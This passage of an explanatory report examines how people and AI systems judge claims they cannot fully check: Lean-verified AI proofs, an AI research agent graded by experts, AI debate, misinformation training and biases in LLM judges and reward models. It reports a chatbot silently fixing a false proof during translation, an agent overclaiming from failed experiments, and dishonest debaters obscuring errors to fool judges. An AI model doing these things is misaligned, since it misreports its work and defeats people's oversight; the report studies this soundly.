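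Human review has been slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and one formally verified. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor.

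Rejecting a badly written proof is usually reasonable, because few people can solve a famous problem but not explain how. In this collection, bad writing is probably a much less reliable sign. One of the most striking manuscripts, on where the Riemann zeta function can equal zero, is 199 pages long, but its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. A specialist can therefore confirm that the theorem is true by comparing those nine lines with the claim and relying on the proof assistant's kernel for the rest, though she may not learn why it is true.

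The written argument may even be wrong when the Lean proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a school-level example, the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. (When x is 0, the expression equals 1 but the false factorisation gives −1.) The chatbot corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid Lean proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" would have concluded that the written proof was sound.

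Bastounis and colleagues then found mismatches between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean version. One step of the paper claims to control a quantity using four extra derivatives (rates of change), but the closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument. They say the Lean proof is no evidence that the paper is right, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs.

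The same researchers prove that no computer program can translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case. That concerns the hardest imaginable cases, and *Paper2Lean*'s experts accepted more than 95% of its translated statements, so in practice the risk is occasional mistranslation. But it does mean that a Lean certificate needs its own check. Henry Yuen, an expert on one of OpenAI's earlier results, wrote that he presumed the proof was correct because there was "supposedly a Lean formalization". This is a fair first guess. If everyone makes it and nobody runs the code or reads the formal statement, though, the certificate becomes one more impressive feature on the cover. (Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, adds that he still needs time to digest the proof.)

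### Experts who already know the question

A program can rarely decide whether a research project answers its question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore used judges who had spent months on the same problem. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to computers for experiments. The two papers' original authors then graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference.

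The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a script that reproduced every result. The authors nevertheless scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a change in the data and, when they failed, concluded that no such method could work. Rerunning its code would have confirmed every number in the paper without revealing that the conclusion was faulty.

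An ordinary reviewer might have missed this. Conference reviewers often work outside their speciality, and nobody expects them to verify every detail. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which a leading conference had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

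The authors weren't ideal judges either. They knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach to the question. Both papers were also badly written, so some of the low scores may reflect presentation, although the objections to the reasoning don't depend on the writing. Such reviews take experts days, so the study covers only two papers. A further run on one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results.

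AI reviewers raised many of the same objections, and the agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. But the experiment included no good papers, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. The results therefore don't show that AI reviewers could replace the authors as judges. The AI reviews also listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

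### Debate as an aid to a weaker judge

If an expert reviewer costs too much, a judge can have the producers check each other. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing one.

A critic can save the judge a lot of work by showing her where to look. Suppose a flood calculation has 1,024 steps, one of them wrong. Its author states the result at the halfway point, the critic says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this with that half. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the judge may be able to check with a calculator.

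The best-known experiment, by Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, used questions about long stories. Two models that had read the story argued for different answers, and the judges saw only the arguments, along with quotations that a tool had verified. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, by contrast, training a single advocate to persuade made people accept more wrong answers. One important difference between the studies, among several, is that Khan's judges always saw arguments from both sides.

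Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Judges did better with debate than when they heard one model argue for an answer it had been assigned. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed when everyone had the same information. This matters for the councillor because she already has both reports, and a quotation from page 40 won't teach her the hydrology she lacks.

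Results on debate from 2025 are mixed. Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge disputed factual claims about subjects such as COVID-19. People were up to about ten percentage points more accurate after two AI advisers had argued opposite sides than after hearing from one. Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how often a weaker model could successfully oversee a much stronger one in four games. Debate had the highest success rate, but it was only 51.7%, compared with less than 14% in each of the other games.

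In the same year, Mahak Agarwal and Divyam Khanna had one model give a true answer and another argue forcefully for a false one, with a third model as judge. The false answer often won, even when small models argued for it, and the judge was often confident in its mistake. However, each side spoke only once, so unlike in a debate with rebuttals, nobody could point out what was wrong with the false argument.

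A harder problem is that a dishonest debater may build an argument so tangled that even an honest expert can't find the faulty step. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but has nothing specific to show the judge. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a set of rules under which an honest debater can win without using much more computation than her opponent. Their proof assumes that small errors in the debaters' probability estimates don't change the conclusion much, and it's unclear how many real arguments meet this condition.

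### When no check is affordable

Sometimes a judge can't check the content because it isn't public. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its model had proved part of a famous problem in physics, but the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. More often, the material is public but the reader has neither the training nor the time to check it.

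The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave one answer in a 2013 essay, *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He had read books by Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary collisions and near misses, and found them convincing. He then found the rebuttals convincing too, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that in this field, his being convinced by an argument was almost no evidence that it was true, so he should ignore the arguments and keep believing what most historians believe. He took the title from "learned helplessness", a psychological term for giving up after repeated failure, though he thinks giving up is often the right response here.

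Bayes' rule supports him. Suppose a reader thinks 10% of the unorthodox claims she hears are true. Writers convince her of 90% of the true claims, but skilled ones also convince her of 80% of the false ones. A convincing argument should then raise her confidence only from 10% to 11%. If she wrongly believes that just 10% of false claims could convince her, she will raise it to 50%.

This policy makes her ignore good arguments along with bad ones. Out of 1,000 such claims, she would be convinced by 90 true ones and 720 false ones. If she acts on none of them, she avoids 720 mistakes but misses 90 good ideas. That is the right choice unless a good idea would help her more than eight times as much as a bad one would hurt her. A new way of taking notes might meet that condition, since a failed attempt wastes only an afternoon, but stopping a prescribed medicine probably wouldn't.

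Alexander doesn't think everyone should ignore every argument. He gives the example of doctors, who constantly hear about plausible cures and mostly rely on other people to check them, waiting for trials and for organisations that review them. This works only if someone takes new claims seriously enough to run the trials, and patients can lose years while everyone else waits.

A reader who can't evaluate an argument may still be able to test its conclusion. In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors in a Vienna maternity ward wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the death rate fell from 18% in April to about 2% in June. Many doctors rejected his explanation that particles from corpses caused childbed fever, and with the science of the time they had no good way to judge it. But they could have tried handwashing on one ward and counted the deaths.

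## Whether this is one skill and whether it can be learned

Teachers can show people how to make spot checks or look up a source, but it's less clear that they can make anyone a better judge in general. A councillor who ignores coloured maps might still be impressed by a famous name on the cover, and learning to spot weak flood reports might not help her with pension reports. If telling substance from presentation is a single skill, people who resist one cue should tend to resist others, and practice in one subject should help in another.

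### How well people do without training

Most of the evidence comes from studies of news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news. On average, people rated true news 1.12 standard deviations more accurate than false news. In the studies with published individual ratings, about 80% of participants rated true news higher, so most people have some discernment without any training.

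People were slightly better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, by 0.32 standard deviations. They were more suspicious of stories that went against their politics, but they were about as good at telling true stories from false ones either way.

These figures probably overstate how well people tell true stories from false ones. Nearly all the false stories came from fact-checking websites, which may pick stories that are easier to recognise as false. Three studies that used headlines collected as they were published found lower discernment and a tendency to believe too much. Asking people to rate accuracy may also make them more careful than usual.

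### Suspicion and discernment

A course on misinformation can make people reject more false news without making them any better at recognising it. Suppose a reader judges 100 true and 100 false headlines before and after such a course:

| | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted | Correct overall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 70 | 30 | 70% | 1.05 |
| After, if she is only more suspicious | 51 | 15 | 68% | 1.05 |
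| After, if she has better discernment | 70 | 15 | 77.5% | 1.56 |

In both outcomes she rejects 85 false headlines instead of 70, so a trial that used only false headlines couldn't tell them apart. The last column comes from *signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed partly from studies of radar operators. It assumes that each headline gives the reader a stronger or weaker impression of truth, and that she accepts it if the impression passes some threshold. The distance between her average impressions of true and false headlines, in standard deviations, is

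d′ = z(share of true headlines accepted) − z(share of false headlines accepted)

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Suspicion raises her threshold but leaves d′ the same. It also costs her more when most news is true. If nine in ten headlines are true, becoming more suspicious lowers her accuracy from 70% to 54%.

Philip Higham and his colleagues warn that the simple difference between ratings of true and false items can mislead too. A very credulous reader with a d′ of 1.05 might accept 95 true headlines and 72 false ones out of 100 of each, a difference of 23. If she becomes more suspicious and accepts 70 and 30, the difference grows to 40, although her d′ hasn't changed. Pfänder and Altay used differences in ratings for their main results but got similar results with d′ in the studies with the necessary data.

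### General ability or knowledge of the subject

Several findings suggest that some people are better judges in general. Reflective people are less impressed by pseudo-profound sentences. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that people who rated such sentences as profound were also worse at telling real news from fake. *Actively open-minded thinking*, a willingness to look for evidence against one's own view, also seems to help. In 1997, Keith Stanovich and Richard West asked students to rate the quality of arguments. The more open-minded students paid more attention to how good the arguments were and less to whether they agreed with them, even after controlling for cognitive ability.

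*Susceptibility to online misinformation*, which pooled 256,337 judgements by 11,561 Americans, also found that analytical thinkers were better at telling true news from false. But education made no significant difference, so if there is a general skill, ordinary schooling may not teach much of it. People who resist one error don't reliably resist others. In 2015, Predrag Teovanović and colleagues measured seven well-known biases in the same people and found only weak correlations between them. Most of those biases, such as overconfidence, had nothing to do with presentation, and nobody seems to have run a similar test on the cues that matter here, such as length, jargon and credentials.

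Part of the case for subject knowledge is that expertise transfers poorly. Many historians misjudged websites despite their training, and neuroscientists who ignored irrelevant neuroscience weren't reliably better at recognising circular explanations. In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, the strength of people's pseudoscientific beliefs best predicted how well they told true health claims from false ones, though the effects were modest.

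People also often fail to use what they know in a new setting. In the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave students a medical puzzle that had the same solution as a story they had just read about an attack on a fortress. Only about 30% used the story unprompted, but most solved the puzzle once the researchers told them the story was relevant. Geoffrey Fong and Richard Nisbett got better results in 1991 by teaching people a statistical rule with examples from either sport or ability testing. People could apply the rule to both subjects straight away. Two weeks later they did worse on the subject they hadn't practised, but still better than people with no training.

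These results fit a mixture of general habit and specific knowledge. Stopping to think gives a reader more chances to notice a problem, but she also needs to know enough to recognise it. A reflective councillor who doesn't know the mathematics may reread the chapter of equations three times and still miss the error.

### Trials of teaching lateral reading

Lateral reading might transfer better than most skills because the reader doesn't need to know the subject, only how to find out who is behind a claim. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* reports a trial that randomly assigned whole classes across an urban school district. Students who practised the method improved significantly at judging the credibility of online material. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) built similar lessons into an online college nutrition course, and students read laterally more often afterwards. That study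 compared scores before and after the lessons, so some of the gain could come from having seen that kind of test before.

A trial with adults found much smaller effects. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) tested two short lessons on a nationally representative sample of 2,666 Germans. One taught people to check the source, and the other to search for the claim itself. Both slightly improved discernment, though some of the gains could have been due to chance. Two weeks later, discernment had risen in every group, including the one with no lesson, and the groups no longer differed detectably.

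The trial found no sign that the lessons backfired by making people suspicious of sources in general. Lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, and searching for claims raised trust in trustworthy ones. The school results may be better because students practised over several lessons, but the trials also differed in their tests and in the ages of the participants.

### The dispute over inoculation games

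Inoculation, named after vaccination, shows people weakened examples of misinformation and explains how these mislead, in the hope that people will resist real misinformation. In the online game Bad News, players learn six common misinformation techniques by spreading humorous falsehoods on a simulated social network. Early trials found that players rated fake news as less reliable after playing.

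Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five of these studies, covering Bad News and a similar game called Go Viral!. When the true and fake items were comparable, players became more likely to call any item false, but no better at telling true from fake.

Supporters of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) applied the same general approach to 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos both improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. But a preprint that pooled individual data from 30 experiments reached the opposite conclusion about inoculation and media literacy training.

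Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that all 33 experiments came from one extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as fake items that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more such experiments won't remove the flaw. He also cites an independent study as confirming that inoculation only raises suspicion, but that study, by Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, not inoculation games. In the United States and Poland, most of these reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones, while in Hong Kong they had no significant effect. In the American follow-up a week later, all the effects had disappeared.

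Suspicion alone doesn't fully explain the effect of inoculating people against misinformation. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a review of 42 studies, found that inoculation lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised that of real information by 0.20, whereas suspicion alone would have lowered both.

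The disagreement may arise because the games teach cues, and a cue helps only when it distinguishes false items from true ones. Someone who has learned to distrust emotional language will do better on a test where false items are more emotional than true ones. If the two are equally emotional, she will just reject more of both. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found a similarly narrow benefit. People who received one form of inoculation were better at recognising false statements in favour of delaying climate action, but not those in favour of taking it.

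The effects also fade. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) followed people for about a month after they had played Bad News or read a short text warning them about a misleading petition against the scientific consensus on climate change. The table gives the effect sizes in standard deviations.

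| | Straight after | 8 or 9 days later | 29 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, effect on belief in the consensus | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Game, effect on distrust of misleading posts | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | No reliable effect |

The game's figures cover only misleading posts, so some of the effect may have been general suspicion. People's memory of the lesson predicted how long the effect lasted better than their motivation did. Rereading the text after eight days improved their memory of it, but the effect on belief wasn't reliably larger than after a single reading. Repeated testing had more success in an earlier experiment described in *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*, where the game's benefit lasted three months with the tests but wore off within two months without them.

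### Whether models that resist one cue resist others

Researchers have tested the same LLM judges on several cues, so we can check whether judges that resist one cue also tend to resist others. In Soumik's experiments, preferences for markdown and for padding correlated at about 0.27 across the five judges. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, strongly favoured markdown but not padding. In the experiment with invented source labels, the effects of date, authorship and education labels on judgements of stories correlated with one another at 0.29 to 0.62 across six judges. All four correlations are positive, as they would be if there were a general ability, but with only five or six judges they could easily be due to chance.

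Newer judges have overcome some biases and not others. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) counted how many judges had a clear bias when a cue was added that should make no difference:

| Cue | Judges from 2024 with a bias (of 2) | Judges from 2026 with a bias (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer | 2 | 0 |
| Claim that most people prefer an answer | 1 | 0 |
| Extra length | 1 | 0 |
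| Sign of authority | 2 | 3 |

However, all five of the newer judges were biased by length when the padding was added to the better answer. They may now penalise padding so heavily that they reject a good answer for it, which would be a new error rather than resistance to length.

Reasoning before the verdict doesn't protect a judge from every cue either. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) falsely told judges that most people preferred the wrong answer. Models trained to reason at length tended to be more easily swayed than ordinary models on questions of preference, though they had some advantage on factual questions. Their written reasoning often began with an independent assessment, then shifted towards the supposed majority view. Step-by-step reasoning had similarly mixed effects in Soumik's tests.

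### Training against one bias

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that training a model against one bias can make another worse. If resistance to cues were a single skill in models, such training should reduce other biases too. They trained a small language model with a reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token (a word or part of a word) in its answers. They did this four times at each of three penalty levels, including zero.

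| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answer | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Without the penalty, training left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues think that shortening an answer removes its hedges, and that reward models treat an answer without hedges as more confident. Some of the fall in accuracy may simply be because a model that writes less has less room to work out an answer. The penalty didn't change accuracy on multiple-choice questions or make the model more likely to give way when a user disagreed with it.

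The usual tests could easily miss such a shift, because they score a fixed set of answers that someone else wrote, while training moves the model towards answers that may not be in that set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set can always distinguish a correction that removed a bias from one that moved it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They recommend training briefly with the corrected reward, then measuring several biases at once, along with accuracy.

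A survey of 30 published works on bias corrections found that none reported enough to show that a bias had been removed and not replaced by another. The corrections may still have worked. Twelve of the works reported that quality improved after training or selection, but they didn't measure enough other biases to rule out a replacement.

An average can also hide a bias. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published correction for length on five reward models. Across all the answers to one set of general questions, the average correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But when they compared answers to the same question, the four leading reward models now scored shorter answers higher. On mathematics problems, all five scored longer answers higher.

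Corrections for a single cue seem to carry over between similar models. *SteerRM* suppressed formatting features found in one reward model. Suppressing the same features in five others also improved accuracy when the wrong answer looked better, but when the right answer looked better, it reduced accuracy more than it had in the original model. Some of the other models had probably been using these features to judge whether an answer was clear.

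### Shared errors

Models are much easier to test than people. A developer can test a model in an afternoon on thousands of pairs of answers that have the same content but different presentation, and the model can judge each version with no memory of the other. If the test reveals a bias, one correction fixes every copy of the model. Until then, every copy makes the same mistakes, and asking several different models helps less than it seems to.

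Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much less. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth roughly this many independent judges:

effective judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could never bring the equivalent above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when they agreed. When the models reasoned before judging, their errors were more alike, and the panel was equivalent to only 1.9 independent judges.

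Using models from different companies barely helped in Kohli's experiment, where errors were nearly as similar across model families as within them. It helped more in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used LLM judges to check product descriptions. The correlation between judges' errors there was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, and 21 judges provided about as much information as 2.6 independent ones. *SynthAVE*'s panel also beat every individual judge, while Kohli's did no better than its best member on one set of questions and worse on the others.

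Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same questions. This comparison favours people, because the answer most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct, even if it was a shared mistake. The estimate also assumes that the people were interchangeable, which hides any tendency of particular people to make the same errors. The effect of repetition on belief shows that people do share some errors, but their mistakes probably still differ more than those of copies of one model, which are identical apart from random variation in the output.

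This matters most when many decisions rely on the same judge. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all five will reject only about one good applicant in 3,000 (0.2⁵). If they all use the same model with the same instructions, they may all reject the same 20% of good applicants, and a weak applicant who learns what the model rates highly can get past all five.
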